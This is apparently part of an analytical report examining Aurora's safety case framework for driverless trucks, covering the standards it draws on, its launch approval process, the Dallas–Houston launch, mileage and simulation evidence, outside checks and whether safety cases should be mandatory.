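The framework brings ISO 26262, SOTIF and UL 4600 into the argument through claim G5.1.1.1.3, which requires Aurora to continually ensure that "prevailing industry best practices and standards are reviewed and adherence documented". The claim comes under G5 (Trustworthy) because it describes an ongoing company practice. Beuse and Lieu suggest that the evidence might include a procedure for finding new standards and a library recording how Aurora conforms to each one. They would also expect evidence under G1 (Proficient) that links the standards to engineering requirements. Without that link,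 Aurora could keep a complete library that has no effect on the truck.

The claim names no standards because, as Beuse and Lieu explain, choosing the right ones is part of what Aurora has to demonstrate. The open wording also lets Aurora adopt new standards without changing the claim. For example, when Aurora published the framework, ISO had issued only a preliminary version of ISO 21448, from 2019. The full standard followed in 2022.

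An outside reader cannot tell from the claim which standards Aurora chose, which editions it used or where it departed from them. "Adherence documented" is also a weak requirement, because a careful record of Aurora's decision not to follow part of a standard might satisfy its literal wording. Wagner and Carlan made a firmer commitment in their own framework, which they designed to produce safety cases that comply with UL 4600 and include arguments for compliance with standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

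The 2025 safety report explains little about how the framework uses these standards. Aurora writes that it has checked internally how far it conforms to several voluntary safety standards and best practices. As examples, it names only four organisations: the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, SAE International and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). That passage does not name the documents or give the results. Elsewhere, Aurora reports that it conforms to one AVSC document, on safety management systems, and that the outside auditor TÜV SÜD also checked its conformance.

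ISO and UL are not among the four. The report describes Aurora's behavioural safety processes as "drawing from" SOTIF and ISO 26262, and lists UL 4600 and both ISO standards among those "applicable to self-driving technology". Neither phrase means that Aurora conforms to these standards. It may well do so, but a company can draw from a standard while leaving out parts of it.

### UL 4600 and the thoroughness of a safety case

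UL 4600 contains long lists of prompts, which Wagner and Carlan compare to the question "Have you considered this?" It sorts them into four levels. Developers must satisfy every mandatory prompt, and every required prompt unless it does not fit their kind of vehicle. They can omit a highly recommended prompt if they give a good reason, and a recommended one without giving any.

One of the highly recommended items is to add up the risks from all hazards. This fills a gap in ISO 26262, which in practice leads engineers to judge hazards one at a time. In an invented example, a truck has 500 hazards, each of which causes a dangerous event once in 100 million hours. Each hazard looks negligible, but together they cause a dangerous event every 200,000 hours, or every 13 million miles at 65 mph.

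UL 4600 does not specify how much total risk would be acceptable. It defines "safe" as meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, which gives whoever writes the safety case a great deal of latitude. Koopman, who led the drafting of the standard, and Widen point this out. A company could therefore satisfy UL 4600 with a clear, thorough argument for a safety target that many people would consider too low. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the requirements are necessary but "possibly not sufficient".

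UL 4600 counts damage to property and the environment and injuries to animals as harm, as well as injuries to people, which are the only harm ISO 26262 counts. Koopman and Widen consider even UL 4600's definition too narrow. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and robotaxis sometimes cause an obstruction by stopping to avoid a crash. A driverless truck that pulls over after a fault could also block an ambulance.

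UL 4600 also has a gap that mattered to Aurora from the start, because it assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle. UL excludes questions about a human driver's vigilance and ability to take control, but Aurora was testing its vehicles on public roads with operators on board. Beuse and Lieu write that Aurora therefore had to add its own claims about supervised road tests. It could draw on guidance that the AVSC had published in 2019 on selecting, training and overseeing such operators.

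Two researchers tested how closely the framework's predecessor, Uber ATG's 2020 framework, conformed to UL 4600. They calculated conformance ratios and analysed the structure of the predecessor's argument, then presented the results at a computer-safety workshop in 2021.

The researchers called the evaluation experimental and noted that Uber's framework did not claim to conform to UL 4600. Uber could have had a relevant procedure without a matching claim in the published tree, so a low ratio would not prove that it neglected its vehicles. The ratios also would not apply directly to Aurora's framework, which came out a year later.

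## How did Aurora use the framework to approve driverless trucks, and who can check the result?

Aurora approves a truck for driverless work by closing its safety case, once it judges that the evidence supports the claims and it has resolved, mitigated or accepted any remaining risks. In the spring of 2025, Aurora closed the safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston and began carrying freight. A board of Aurora's own senior leaders makes these decisions.

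### From a claim to a launch decision

Once Aurora has tailored the list of claims and each claim has a team, staff both inside and outside engineering gather the evidence. For an earlier safety case for vehicles with an operator on board, Aurora said engineers wrote performance reports, operations staff wrote training and incident procedures, and the government relations team worked out how to collect data and report it to officials. Teams must also provide traceability, a documented link between the evidence and the claim it supports.

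When a team is confident in its evidence, Aurora assesses whether that evidence is sufficient for the claim in this safety case. Aurora's account does not identify the assessors, which matters because the team that gathered the evidence has an interest in finding it sufficient.

If the truck passes a requirement's test, Aurora adds the result to the evidence and closes the claim. If the truck fails, Aurora treats the failure as a risk that someone must resolve or mitigate, or that the Safety Review Board must accept. Suppose a fully loaded truck with one failed brake circuit has a stopping distance 20 metres over the limit on a wet road. Engineers could resolve the problem by changing the brakes and repeating the test. Aurora could mitigate it by keeping heavy loads off the road in rain. Or the board could accept it because a brake failure, a full load and rain will rarely coincide. The safety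 case can close in any of these ways, even though accepting the risk does nothing to shorten the stopping distance. Someone who knows only that a safety case is closed cannot tell how many such risks the board accepted.

The board reviews the status of the safety cases every quarter, including their assumptions and open findings. It also examines the outstanding risks together, in what Aurora calls a Global Risk Review, so it can notice small risks that add up. Before a launch, it can approve the plan, attach restrictions or postpone the launch. Aurora says it sets an acceptable level of performance for each ODD and compares the truck's measured performance with that level, but it has not published the levels.

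The board's members run functions such as software, hardware and operations, and each is responsible for the risks from their own function. One advantage is that a head of software who accepts a software risk also has the staff to reduce it later. But that person is helping to approve their own department's work, and Aurora considers business factors alongside safety in its release process. The chief executive, who is ultimately accountable for safety, also has to answer to investors for the launch date.

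### Dallas to Houston

The launch date moved several times. In 2021 Aurora expected to have trucks in commercial service in late 2023, which implied a closed safety case by then. By November 2022, Aurora (2022) was telling investors that it planned to launch by the end of 2024. A year later Aurora (2023) reported "strong progress toward closing our Safety Case", and in July 2024 Aurora (2024) still expected to launch that year. Aurora's March 2025 safety report described the safety case as about to close, and the first commercial driverless trips took place at the end of April.

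The delays are equally consistent with the safety case holding back the launch and with the technology taking longer than planned. An outsider would need to know which claims in the safety case were still open at each date to tell the difference.

Aurora did give investors a summary figure, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, which was a weighted percentage showing how complete the claims in the driverless safety case for the route were. Such a figure tracks progress on the safety case, but it is easy to misread as a measure of safety. If a safety case has 500 equally weighted claims, 99% complete leaves five open, and the percentage doesn't show whether those five concern training records or the backup brakes. The last claims to close may also be the hardest. Even 100% would not show how much risk the board had accepted.

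Aurora's rival Kodiak has used a similar figure. In September 2026, Kodiak said its safety case for driverless long-haul trucking was 93% complete and that it still expected to start commercial operations by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

Aurora limited its first driverless service to trips between its own terminals south of Dallas and north of Houston, so its staff could inspect the trucks before and after each trip. It left driverless operation in bad weather for later. When Aurora (2025) announced the launch on 1 May, the trucks had covered just over 1,200 miles without a driver, equal to five or six one-way trips. The case for removing the operator therefore rested almost entirely on simulation, track tests and supervised driving.

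A couple of weeks after the launch, Paccar, which built the truck, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the cab, as Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) confirms. Aurora's safety case had concluded that the truck was acceptably safe with no one in the cab. The request shows that the closed safety case had not settled the question for Paccar. It does not prove Aurora's conclusion wrong, because a manufacturer may want more caution than the safety case requires.

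### Driverless miles and a second truck

Aurora's driverless miles passed 100,000 in early October 2025, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By the end of June the total had reached nearly 440,000. Many of these miles were probably driven with an observer on board, even though they count as driverless. In late 2025, Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) still described freight service without a driver in the cab as due in the second quarter of 2026.

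Aurora promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its trucks would no longer have an observer on board once it moved to a new fleet based on International's LT Series. It unveiled the fleet in July 2026. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics that a roadside assistance specialist might sometimes ride in the back seat on longer routes to help with problems such as a breakdown, but would neither drive nor monitor the system.

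A truck with different hardware needs its own safety case, and Aurora completed one before putting the new fleet on the road, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. The old truck's evidence about how the software plans a lane change might largely carry over, but Aurora would presumably need new evidence about braking distances and the redundant systems that its manufacturing partner, Roush, installs.

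The range of the long-range lidar, which measures distance with laser light, has also increased, from just over 450 metres in the 2025 safety report to a kilometre. On a call with investors in July, Aurora (2026) described this as more than 34 seconds of reaction time at highway speed. That is correct for a truck at 65 mph, which covers about 29 metres a second, but it assumes a clear line of sight, so the longer range doesn't help the truck detect a stopped car hidden just over the brow of a hill.

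By July 2026 the network had 10 driverless routes, according to Aurora (2026). Transport Topics lists five pairs of cities, so Aurora apparently counts each direction separately. The company expected to have 20 to 25 driverless trucks running by the end of September and 200 by the end of the year. At 500 miles a day each, 200 trucks would cover 440,000 miles in less than five days. Any risk the board accepted for a handful of trucks would then come up far more often.

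Aurora reports no collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver in its driverless miles, which does not rule out collisions that Aurora blames on someone else. Even if the claim is accurate, 440,000 miles without an attributable collision is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 147,000 miles. The record provides almost no information about deaths, for which Kalra and Paddock's calculation called for 275 million miles. If the observers could have intervened, the record is even weaker evidence of how safe an empty truck would be.

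### The 29 simulated crashes

In one published test, Aurora used the available data to recreate, in simulation, fatal collisions between 2018 and 2022 that involved human-driven heavy trucks on the route between Dallas and Houston. In 29 of them, the Aurora Driver could have been driving the vehicle that set off the crash. Aurora concluded that its system would have prevented all 29.

This evidence is relevant because it comes from real, fatal crashes on the launch route. Some of the result is also easy to believe, because a computer does not look at a phone or fall asleep and so should avoid crashes with those causes.

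But 29 crashes is a small sample. If they were a random sample of the fatal crashes that human truck drivers cause on that road, preventing all of them would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence. The simulations also depend on how accurately Aurora could reconstruct speeds and positions, and Aurora ran them with its own tools. Aurora doesn't say whether its engineers had already used the same crashes while developing the software. If they had, the result would be weaker evidence that the software can prevent crashes it wasn't developed on.

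The choice of crashes limits the test more than any of this. All 29 began with a human driver's mistake, but an automated truck can make mistakes that a human would not, as the robotaxi did when it lost track of the rear half of a bus. The 29 crashes happened over five years, or about six a year, so a system that prevented them all but caused seven new fatal crashes a year would score 29 out of 29 while making the road more dangerous.

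### What outsiders have checked

In June 2024 Aurora hired the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety management system, the policies and routines a company uses to find risks and decide what to do about them. The auditors spent two months reviewing documents and interviewing the chief executive, the heads of the safety organisation and randomly chosen employees. According to Aurora, they found that the system was effective and went beyond the industry guidance they were checking it against.

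An audit like this can reveal that a company has documented a reporting system but doesn't use it, and the random interviews make it harder for the company to pretend otherwise. The audit also supports the safety case's claims about the safety management system. But it did not cover the whole safety case, and it finished months before Aurora closed the case for Dallas to Houston. The auditors could confirm that Aurora had a sound process for deciding whether to accept a risk without judging whether any particular decision was right.

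Aurora also has an external Safety Advisory Board, set up in 2021. Its five members include Adrian Lund, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and Jeff Runge, a former head of NHTSA. They meet Aurora every month and have ridden in its vehicles. Their experience equips them to question Aurora's decisions, but they only advise and have no vote in the launch process Aurora describes.

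Paccar had the most visible effect of any outside party on how the trucks ran. Aurora depended on Paccar's trucks, so Paccar could influence how they ran without finding a flaw in the safety argument.

Members of the public can read the upper claims and the safety report, but they cannot match each claim to its evidence. Beuse and Lieu recommended in 2023 that a company should summarise its safety case in a report that sets out the claims and puts the evidence in context, so that readers don't have to go through thousands of documents. Aurora's 2025 safety report follows the framework's five principles and explains many of its methods, but it does not go through the claims one by one with the evidence for each.

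### How safe is safe enough?

To approve driverless trucks, Aurora must have had at least rough answers to both questions Martyn Thomas asked in 2019: how safe is safe enough, and what evidence would show it?

Aurora says that before each launch it sets an acceptable level of safety performance and measures the truck against it. Outsiders do not know what that level is. Aurora could easily publish a simple target, such as half the human rate of fatal crashes, but no developer could drive enough miles to verify it before launch. The threshold therefore has to be based on substitutes, such as simulation results and the rate of system faults. If Aurora published those, other engineers could debate whether they predict real crashes, as Thomas was asking.

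Aurora has done more on evidence. In October 2025 the AVSC, an industry consortium, issued guidance that Aurora contributed to on how developers should support the lowest-level claims in a safety case. Beuse wrote that it works with any style of safety case, including GSN. Testable claims would be an improvement on phrases such as "suitably robust". For example, a team can test whether a loaded truck stops from 65 mph within 120 metres on a dry road, but the test can't show that 120 metres is short enough. Someone still has to choose and defend that figure, and a company could follow guidance on evidence carefully while choosing figures that are too lenient.

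Waymo's 2020 framework, by contrast, describes methods for judging readiness but has no tree of claims. An outsider would need the claims, the methods and the results together to check a launch decision properly.

### Should safety cases be compulsory?

Beuse and Lieu want every developer of self-driving vehicles to share its safety case openly, but they oppose a legal requirement to have one. They argue that a safety case is useful because it makes a company examine itself. Under a mandate, they say, staff would write it to satisfy the rule, making it a "check-the-box exercise", and enforcement would reduce its value further. Enforcement is the more serious concern because an engineer who expects a regulator to punish any admitted weakness has a reason not to write it down, and leaving it out misleads the people who rely on the safety case.

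However, the companies that most need to examine themselves are the least likely to do so voluntarily. A voluntary system also lets each company decide what outsiders may see, and Aurora has kept most of its evidence private even though it favours openness. Commercial pressure can discourage candour just as enforcement can, since a company with a launch date to meet already has a reason to play down a weakness. Compulsion also has a precedent, since Britain was requiring written safety reports from hazardous chemical sites in the 1980s.

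The box-ticking objection is strongest against a rule that prescribes which claims a safety case must make. A regulator could instead require each company to have a safety case, let the company choose its structure, and reserve the right to inspect the evidence. That would preserve the flexibility that Beuse and Lieu value, but it would require inspectors who could find the weak points among hundreds of claims. Beuse and Lieu warn that regulators would first have to learn how to read a safety case.

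US rules required less than this when Aurora launched its driverless trucks. Beuse and Lieu noted in 2023 that no federal vehicle standard set performance requirements for an automated driving system. NHTSA encouraged developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment, and Aurora's 2025 report was its fourth. Aurora did have to report certain crash data to regulators, who can use it to partly check the company's collision count, but only after the trucks are on the road.

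California has moved more slowly than Texas. In August 2026 Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union had sued to have the rules repealed, Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. The union is suing the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*. The permits cover testing, whereas Aurora already runs a commercial service in Texas.
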